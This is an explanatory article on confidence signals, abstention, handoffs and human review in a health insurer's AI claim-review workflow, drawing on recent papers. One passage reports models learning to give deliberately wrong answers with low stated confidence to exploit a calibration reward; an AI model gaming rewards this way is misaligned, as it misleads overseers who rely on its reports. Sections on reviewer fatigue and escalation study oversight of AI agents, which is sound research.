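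Each of the 20 models tested received a utility score between 0 and 1 summarising its performance. The score averages the model's results under different limits on how many of its responses reach the user, with refusals replacing the rest.

| Model | Right on questions with an answer | Refused questions without one | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.7346 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.7298 |
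| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.8232 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 points more accurate than the older GPT-5, yet its utility was very slightly lower because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility of all 20 models, with about the same accuracy as GPT-5.

These models ran with extended reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for four models, all four answered more questions correctly and refused fewer unanswerable ones. Utility rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna at the highest setting but fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5.

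In another comparison, a short hint about refusing also raised utility for all four models. Asking them to assess the risk of each question before answering worked less reliably. With Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, the hint raised utility from 0.663 to 0.768, while the request to assess risk raised it only to 0.666. The insurer should therefore decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error itself, instead of asking the drafter to judge the stakes case by case.

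The benchmark's estimates of how much harm each error does are rough. Language models made them by looking at four questions at a time and picking the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Twenty-five graduate students did the same for 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a 0.71 correlation with the models'. That is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right in absolute terms. The judges also imagined an ordinary adult relying on the answer, which differs from the situation of a patient who never sees the model.

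The mix of questions matters even more for the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing is the correct response to half of the benchmark's questions, which favours cautious models. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably beat GPT-5 in a workload where nearly every question has an answer. The ranking also depends on C. It is fairly stable for values between 0.5 and 4 but changes substantially from 16 upwards, where needless refusals are heavily penalised and models that attempt more questions do better.

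### When is a flag not worth raising?

A system that flags every case never releases a confident error, but it leaves all the work to the physicians. The $50 review cost in the invented example left out the harm to patients from the wait. If the average delay does $200 worth of harm, a flag costs $250, and the chance of error needed to justify it rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

This makes flagging 1,000 cases the cheapest policy, at $850,000 in total. Reviewing all 10,000 costs $2.5 million, not much less than the $3.0 million for releasing everything unchecked. For a patient with a weakening leg, the harm from waiting could be much greater than $200, so such a file may need both a lower threshold for review and a faster review.

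Needless flags cost even more when reviewers are scarce. Lei and colleagues derive their price for refusals from a shared budget, in which each needless refusal uses one unit of a limited capacity to help. The right price is the value of one more unit of that capacity. If the insurer's physicians have time for only 1,000 reviews and a needless flag displaces a case with a 4% chance of being wrong, the insurer loses a review that would have saved $400 on average, even though the physician's time cost only $50.

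Raising the threshold for flags would free up capacity, but it would also release more errors. Better flags can reduce both the demand on capacity and the number of errors released. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to predict whether answers from a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, were right. The system showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right was above a threshold, which was 65% or 85% in the main tests. They compared the selector with the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true, adjusted to match past results.

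On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the selector let through 30.9% of the answers instead of 20.2%, and the share of wrong answers among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers then used the selector on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, without adjusting it. It still beat the model's own estimate but scored worse than a system that never answers. An insurer that tunes its flags on back surgery would need to retest them before using them on heart surgery.

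## Can a model's signal of uncertainty be trusted?

A rule such as "release the recommendation only if the chance of error is below 0.5%" requires an estimate of that chance. Engineers get one from a language model by reading its token probabilities, asking it how sure it is, comparing its answers across several runs, or comparing them with other models' answers.

### Where do the estimates come from?

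A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score, often using a geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.71. Calculating the score takes almost no extra computation if the provider reveals the probabilities, but some providers don't. The score also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. If a model splits its probability between "no physiotherapy documented" and "no record of physiotherapy", each phrase scores low even though they mean the same thing.

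Users can ask any model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage. But the reply is itself generated text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make it more overconfident. Developers can train models to state more accurate confidence levels, but *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poorly designed reward can favor wrong answers. Suppose a model that states confidence c gets −(1 − c)² points for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, it earns −0.24 on average. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero, it earns almost 0, and 0 is the highest possible score. Adding one point for every right answer fixes this,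 because the honest attempt then earns 0.36 on average. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with exploitable rewards can learn to give deliberately wrong answers with low confidence on realistic question sets.

Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

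Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the insurer asks the record reader ten times whether the patient did physiotherapy. Eight answers mean "no", one means "yes" and one means "can't tell", so the entropy is 0.64. If all ten mean "no", the entropy is 0.

Software can measure disagreement between different models in the same way, using one answer from each. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. It is weaker still if the models read each other's answers first, since several may repeat one early mistake. Lin and colleagues describe a method that checks whether a model would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages. It is simpler to collect all the answers before sharing any.

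None of these signals deals well with an error that a model makes every time. If the scan of pages 201 to 214 is gibberish, the record reader may write "no physiotherapy documented" with high token probabilities, state 95% confidence and repeat the answer in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero even though the answer is wrong. A second vendor's model reading the same scan may well agree. Repeated sampling is good at exposing arbitrary guesses, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but only because those answers vary.

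### Why are calibration and ranking different?

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

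calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Ranking refers to whether a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

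A model can do perfectly on one and terribly on the other. In this invented example, two models each write ten recommendations, of which eight are right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight right ones | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in the two wrong ones | 80% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 19.8 points |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give the insurer no way to tell which two recommendations to review. Model B is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet a cut-off at 97% confidence would separate them from its other recommendations. The insurer could find that cut-off by checking past cases.

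Terven and colleagues compared ways of filtering Qwen3-14B's answers. They asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. Rescaling these probabilities to fit past results cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, from 0.314 to 0.189. The ranking score stayed at 0.779 because the rescaling didn't change the order of the probabilities. Their separately trained selector raised the ranking score to 0.852.

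Rescaling still made a large difference. With the raw numbers, the filter released 71.0% of answers, of which 35.7% were wrong. After rescaling, it released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. But at the stricter threshold, 85%, it released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21%. Calibration kept the filter from releasing answers based on inflated numbers, and better ranking let the selector identify more of the good answers.

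### Do the signals work for agents?

Most of these methods come from research on single questions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested them on five models, most of them fairly small, that carried out customer-service and other tool-using tasks over many turns. Each signal had to predict whether the finished task was a success. The ranking scores below average the best-performing variant for each model and task set, so they flatter every method somewhat:

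| Signal | Extra work per task | Average ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One more call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to a judge model | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

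No method was reliable everywhere. How well token probabilities worked depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging over all turns gave a ranking score of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave about 0.23, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 240 combinations tested, 91 scored below 0.5.

Agreement between runs was also a poor sign of accuracy, as one would expect when a model repeats its mistakes. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its extra runs failed too. When the judge model compared outcomes, agreement had a ranking score of 0.342, meaning that failed runs tended to look more consistent than successful ones. An insurer that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy could therefore send its physicians the wrong files.

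One response is to combine signals and learn from past mistakes how much weight to give each. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) gives each worker its own verifier, trained on outputs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The verifier's inputs include stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between runs, along with scores on criteria that people wrote for that worker. The insurer would need physicians to label a few hundred record summaries before relying on the signals.

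### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model's confidence figures could be sensible and still have no effect on whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first gave the models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain, and measured confidence from the answer probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

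GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence causes the model to abstain or answer, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence internally. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, and added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence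 in the answer options, and about a quarter from changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

These models act on confidence, but that doesn't make the confidence accurate. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probabilities did, yet it also helped predict abstention in all four models. A model can therefore withhold or give an answer partly because of its stated confidence, the less reliable signal.

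Written thresholds were also unreliable. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Given the same instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. The insurer would have to retest its wording for every model it uses.

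### Do abstentions fall on the right questions?

A model can reduce its errors just by answering fewer questions, so a lower error rate doesn't show that it abstains on the right ones. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a model answer or abstain, then requiring its best guess whenever it abstained. The guess showed whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

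I-CALM is a prompt that requests a confidence level, gives the scoring (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and lists five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Zong and colleagues compared it with a simple cut-off on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

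| Model | Questions answered | Errors caught: cut-off / I-CALM | Right answers kept: cut-off / I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 66.0% / 63.6% | 82.2% / 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 47.6% / 50.1% | 85.2% / 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 63.6% / 68.5% | 63.9% / 80.5% |

The abstentions were clearly better than random. With random abstention, the first two models would have kept only 56% and 71% of their right answers. But the paper's headline improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality is an average of the percentage changes for the three models. Most of it comes from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. For GPT-5 mini, the simple cut-off was slightly better.

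With I-CALM, 32% of the answers Gemini released were wrong, as were 36% of GPT-5 mini's and 52% of Llama's. Simply telling a model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain could be worse than giving no such instruction. With that instruction, Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions.

Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour, but raising the announced reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 made it abstain much more. Writing "a wrong denial costs $50,000" into the drafter's instructions might therefore have little effect.

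Training a model to abstain is an alternative to prompting it. Terven and colleagues compared their selector with four versions of reinforcement learning, each run three times, in which Qwen3-14B gained points for right answers, lost points for wrong ones and got zero for abstaining. On TriviaQA, the selector averaged 0.042 points per question and the best trained version averaged 0.009, barely above the zero a model would get for never answering. None of the planned comparisons between the trained versions was conclusive, and results varied a lot between runs.

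This doesn't rule out training, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the trained models from 504. The learning signal also had a weakness. The method compares several responses to the same question, so if all of them are answers, a larger penalty for answering lowers every reward by the same amount and the model learns nothing from the increase. Still, the selector is the more practical choice for the insurer, because it can run outside the drafter and doesn't require retraining it.

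### How does uncertainty build up over many steps?

The obvious way to estimate the reliability of a whole workflow is to multiply the confidence of its steps. If the record reader and the drafter are each right 90% of the time, this gives 81%. But the product is only correct if their errors are unrelated. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the general formula:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

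Here ρ is the correlation between the two successes. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that both steps are right is 85.5%, and at ρ = 1 it is 90%. The estimate for the whole can therefore be wrong even when each step is perfectly calibrated.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds if the steps' outcomes are positively correlated, and overestimates it if the agent is overconfident. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect in short chains of questions, and that correlation became substantial in longer runs in a simulated household. In their tests, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

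Other methods weight the steps by importance. Lin and colleagues summarise one from 2025, called SAUP, as:

U = Σ wₜuₜ

Each step t has an uncertainty uₜ and a weight wₜ that depends on how critical the step is in its context. For example, if the record reader has an uncertainty of 0.30 and a weight of 0.6, the guideline searcher 0.10 and 0.3, and the drafter 0.05 and 0.1, the weighted total is 0.215. This is higher than the plain average of 0.15 because the most uncertain step also has the largest weight.

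*UProp* (2025) instead splits the uncertainty at each step into a part that comes from the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions. The drafter's uncertainty about how to apply the policy might be small, while the uncertainty inherited from the summary is large. The insurer would then know to reread the records instead of rewriting the draft.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both methods need token probabilities, repeated runs or labelled past runs, which users of commercial models often don't have. In its own tests, SAUP improved ranking by up to 20% over looking only at the last step. But when Bouchard and Chauhan adapted its approach to their customer-service tasks, the best version averaged 0.434, below both guessing and the last-step rule. Although that version wasn't an exact copy of SAUP, the result is a reason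 to test such formulas locally before using them.

### How does a doubt disappear at a handoff?

A good confidence estimate is wasted if the next component never receives it. Suppose the record reader returns "no physiotherapy found, 70% confident, 14 pages unreadable", and the orchestrator shortens this to "no physiotherapy found" to save space. The drafter then writes "the patient has not completed the required physiotherapy". If someone prompts the drafter for a confidence estimate, it may well output 98%, because its sentence agrees with everything it received.

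*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of uncertainty between components to the formats in which they exchange work. A form with a field for "physiotherapy: yes/no" contains the same "no" whether the record reader was certain or almost undecided. A later component can look for signs that the "no" is weak, but it can't recover the original doubt. When Shi and colleagues passed an uncertainty signal along with the result, overconfidence fell in every model they tested.

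Ordinary condensing can remove a signal of uncertainty. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries dropped the meaning of an "unverified" label in 10% to 13% of cases, and that notes written to an agent's memory dropped it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Memory is especially risky because a guess stored without its confidence level can be retrieved weeks later as a fact. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes the same pattern for limits on how a fact may be used, which tend to be lost while the fact is kept.

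Even a doubt that is passed on may stop affecting what happens next. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), an agent has to send out a document that first needs a security approval. The record still shows that the approval is missing, but the next agent treats this as background information and may go ahead without it. A handoff therefore has to state what the next component must do about the doubt.

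The insurer could use a record like this one for every important claim:

| Field | Entry for the physiotherapy claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | No physiotherapy found in the readable pages |
| Evidence | Pages 1–200 and 215–240, read as scanned text |
| Confidence | 70%, stated by the record reader and not yet compared with past results |
| Not checked | Pages 201–214, which are unreadable |
| Required next | Read the page images or phone the clinic before any denial |

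An ordinary program should copy the record from step to step so that no model can shorten it. The models can still write summaries, but the original record stays attached. The first gate can block any denial whose last field is still open.

The written fields matter more than the percentage. Shi and colleagues argue that a single number doesn't show why a result is doubtful or what would help. A confidence of 70% could reflect unreadable pages, an ambiguous policy or two conflicting notes, and each needs a different response. They propose passing along part of the model's internal state, which could preserve more detail, but a physician can't read it and a model from another company probably couldn't use it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes a simpler version that keeps the confidence score and a written reason in the agent's history, without extra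 model calls.

### How do people read expressed confidence?

The signal also has to make sense to the person reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's confidence was also worse than the models' internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

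Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, by contrast, found that adding hedges didn't help people judge answers. The results likely differ because hedges can help people find mistakes when they appear mainly on doubtful answers, but not when they appear in every explanation.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence also passes on the model's errors. If the record reader is 95% confident because every reading of the garbled scan gives the same result, accurately reporting that confidence will reassure the physician about a wrong denial. A warning that "Pages 201 to 214 were unreadable" would be more useful, since the physician can act on it without knowing how far to trust the model's percentages. A program can often produce that warning by itself by checking whether each scanned page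 contains recognisable words.

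## Which cases should be sent to a person?

A physician signs every recommendation in the insurer's workflow but has time to reread the records behind only some of them. Choosing the right ones to check can matter as much as having a better model. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied this with photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm alone had about 4%. The rate fell to about 3.5% when the algorithm handled some photographs by itself and the doctors concentrated on the rest. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so the doctors' time was more useful on the harder ones, where several doctors could look at each image.

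### When does a review pay for itself?

Let p be the chance that a result is right, d the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and L the loss if the error goes out. A review prevents the loss only when the result is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it pays when:

(1 − p) × d × L > cost of the review

If reviewers catch every error, d is 1 and this matches Chow's rule with the insurer's costs. The earlier calculation for 10,000 invented recommendations used d = 1. Suppose instead that physicians catch only half of the errors in the recommendations they review. This figure is also invented, since real detection rates depend on the task and have to be measured.

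| Policy | Total cost if physicians catch every error | Total cost if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Review the 1,000 flagged cases | $650,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Review all 10,000 cases | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Review flagged cases, then recheck those left unchanged | $688,000 | $1,294,000 |

With weaker reviewers, a $50 review is worth its cost only if the chance of error is at least 1%, up from 0.5%. Unflagged cases are wrong 0.67% of the time, so reviewing everything, previously the cheapest policy, now costs more than reviewing only the flagged cases.

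A second review of the flagged cases is a much better use of the time. After the first review, 120 errors remain among the 880 unchanged cases, so reviewing one of those cases again saves about $680 on average. As with two verifiers, this holds only if the second physician's oversights are unrelated to the first's.

The rule also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct results. Suppose a physician wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations, and each mistake costs the same $10,000. These mistakes would cost an average of $99 per unflagged case, while catching errors would save only $33, so reviewing unflagged cases would do more harm than good even if the review were free.

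### Are close votes the best ones to check?

When several models answer the same question, the split between them gives an easy estimate of p, and close votes seem the obvious ones to check. Krishnamaneni tested this idea in the model where nine workers vote yes or no and a verifier's verdict can replace the majority's.

In this model, each worker is wrong 20% of the time under ordinary conditions. In 10% of cases, the workers share a failure, such as a bad source they all rely on, and most of them are wrong together. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time in either condition. The benefit of checking a case is the majority's chance of error, given how the workers' votes split, minus the verifier's chance of error.

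Krishnamaneni compared three ways of allocating the same number of checks: checking the close votes (5–4 and 6–3), checking cases at random, and starting with the vote splits where a check has the largest expected benefit.

| Worker error in a shared failure | Share of cases checked | Final error, no checks | Close votes | Random | Ranked by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
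| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes is the best policy at 80% but does worse than picking at random at 90%. The model's formula for the majority's chance of error at each split explains the reversal:

| Vote | Majority wrong (80% worker error in a shared failure) | Majority wrong (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
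| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

Out of 10,000 cases, ordinary conditions produce about 1,208 unanimous right answers and practically no unanimous wrong ones. Shared failures add about 134 unanimous wrong answers if workers err 80% of the time during those failures, and 387 if they err 90% of the time. At the 90% rate, almost one in four unanimous verdicts is wrong, so unanimous verdicts deserve review first. Under the close-vote rule, more than two thirds of checks go to 6–3 votes, which are the safest of all because a severe shared failure rarely leaves three workers right.

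At the insurer, a severe shared failure could be a garbled scan that leads every model to report no physiotherapy. Sending the unanimous verdict to a physician helps only if the physician can check something other than the scan. Krishnamaneni also tried a verifier that is always wrong during shared failures. In the 80% setting, checking every case with this verifier gave an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checks.

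The votes are synthetic, and the benefit ranking requires knowing the exact error rates. People running a real workflow don't know how severe its shared failures are. Krishnamaneni suggests collecting trusted answers for a sample of cases at every vote margin, including the unanimous ones.

### Can sending more cases to a person make a system less safe?

So far d has been a fixed number, but reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when each extra case wears the reviewer down. The cases are 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Simple rules and a language model score each action for risk, and those above a threshold go to a simulated person. After ℓ reviews, that person's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

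reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th case, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
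|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the threshold for sending an action to a person is too high, dangerous actions never reach the reviewer. If it is too low, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention, and dangerous ones later in the queue get through.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. The very high failure rates also reflect a weak risk score on deliberately hard cases. The labels are debatable too, since three reviewer personas played by a language model agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

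Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would add to the cost of each extra review. Suppose one extra review lowers a physician's detection rate by 0.1 percentage points on the next 50 flagged cases, 12 of which are wrong. The expected loss is 12 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $120, on top of $50 for the physician's time. If the physician catches half of all errors, the extra review is worth its cost only when the chance of error is above 3.4%, compared with 1% without this effect.

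Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a router to account for fatigue by tracking how many cases the person has already handled. On four sets of images, with the same division of work, it was more accurate than routers that assume constant human performance. The people were again simulated, this time with a short warm-up before their accuracy fell, so the insurer would still have to find out when its own physicians start to tire.

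A cap on reviewers' workload is easier to set up. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and period. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation slows the workflow, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep the skills they need for reviewing. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, a patient with a weakening leg can't wait long if the workflow is slowed.

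### Should confidence or severity decide?

Routing by confidence sends the results most likely to be wrong. Routing by severity and reversibility sends those that would do the most lasting harm. Each uses only part of the review rule, as these invented files show, with physicians who catch half of the errors:

| File | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for missing pages | 20% | $100 | $10 |
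| Recommendation based on a partly unreadable scan | 5% | $10,000 | $250 |
| Denial for a patient losing strength in a leg | 0.5% | $50,000 | $125 |

Ranking files by confidence alone would put the request for pages first, although reviewing it isn't worth $50. If the insurer ranked by severity alone, the denial would come first, even though reviewing the doubtful recommendation is worth twice as much. If physicians' time is the tightest limit, the insurer should rank files by the value of review per minute. The denial would then come first if it took ten minutes to review and the recommendation took thirty.

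When confidence figures are unreliable, it is still safer to choose cases for human review by severity, because an organisation can estimate the harm of a wrong denial without using a model. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review anything irreversible, novel or low-confidence.

Leaving the choice to the model is a poor alternative because models differ widely in how readily they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The models received an accuracy figure for each type of case and then chose whether to act on their prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that the estimate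 for it was above 100%.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should send a case to a person when its chance of being right is below 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B this ratio raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%, and training on worked examples of the calculation raised it to nearly 100%. But an ordinary program can do the same arithmetic without any training.

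A reviewer also needs to know where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. A risk score can identify a suspicious application, but a reviewer must then search it for mistakes. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. The simulation assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors reviewed, while searching one part of an application takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time.

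The goal was to bring 27 states and districts below a 6% payment error rate. Risk scores alone did so in 25, flags alone in 19 and the combination in 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Much of the combination's advantage comes from the assumed times and success rates, and nobody has yet shown that AI can flag these errors so reliably. Still, the result is another reason to tell the physician which pages were unreadable instead of just marking the file "high risk".

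### When is the person more likely to be right than the model?

A model's low confidence doesn't mean that a person will do better, since some cases are hard for both. Learned deferral trains a system to recognise the cases where the person has the advantage. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, if all errors cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer when:

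chance that the model's best answer is right ≤ chance that the expert is right

Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. It trains the model on examples that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, so the model can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly.

In one test, experts simulated from real people's labels for small photographs were right about 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for a method that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately and picks the higher. But the combined system sent 48% of the photographs to the expert, compared with about 21% for the other method, so the accuracy comparison isn't fair for an insurer with a fixed number of physicians.

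Routing can also treat groups of people unequally. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that detect hateful or offensive tweets, using a simulated expert that was about equally accurate for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. The model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 0.226 higher for African-American English than for other tweets. Combining the model with the expert through confidence scores roughly doubled this gap to 0.449, although the expert's own gap was only 0.03. The insurer would have to compare error rates between groups of patients for the whole system, not just for the model and the physicians separately.

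The training data is probably the biggest obstacle. Past files record what physicians decided, but often not whether those decisions were right. If the insurer treats those decisions as correct, physicians appear infallible and the system learns to send them too many cases.

### Does the order of the queue matter?

The value of a review can also depend on which other cases are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that share one person and can search for missing information, ask for it or continue with other work. It proves that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal.

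Suppose each answer takes the physician an hour. Case A is very urgent, but its workers have two hours of other work left. Case B is less urgent but can't continue without an answer. The physician should answer B first, since A can still finish on time. Then a third case, C, arrives that is also stuck and is fairly urgent. The best order is now C, A, B, so A has moved ahead of B although neither case has changed.

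Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Across 864 synthetic cases, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes that the person's answers are always correct. It shows that asking earlier can be better when the agent has other work to do while the person answers. The record reader should therefore report unreadable pages as soon as it finds them, not after the drafter has finished.

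### What does a random audit find that the other rules miss?

If every model reads the garbled scan with high confidence, routing by confidence won't send the case to a physician. Learned deferral will miss it too unless its training data includes similar failures, and routing by severity will send it only if the output is serious enough. A random audit gives every released case a known chance of a thorough check, regardless of these signals.

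SNAP already has such an audit. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors reread the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. This lets them find errors such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI couldn't flag those errors because they leave no trace in the documents. In the simulation, flags alone couldn't bring Massachusetts's error rate below 6% because too few of its errors were detectable.

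Audits need larger samples as a model improves, because its errors become rarer. With 60 errors among the insurer's 9,000 unflagged cases, a sample of 100 has a 51% chance of containing none. It takes about 450 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for calibration: the number of labelled cases needed to detect errors in a model's stated confidence is at least on the order of 1 divided by the error rate, or about 150 cases at the insurer's rate of 0.67%.

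More output from the model can't replace those labels. A well-calibrated model and an overconfident one can give the same answers with the same confidence, and only the true answers show which is which. This also applies when a second model judges the output without access to the true answers.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) finds a similar weakness in partial audits, which reveal least when a long, mostly correct text contains a few hidden errors. If one claim in a 200-claim case file is wrong, checking ten claims at random has a 5% chance of finding it. In a 40-claim file, the chance is 25%, which is a reason to keep case files short.

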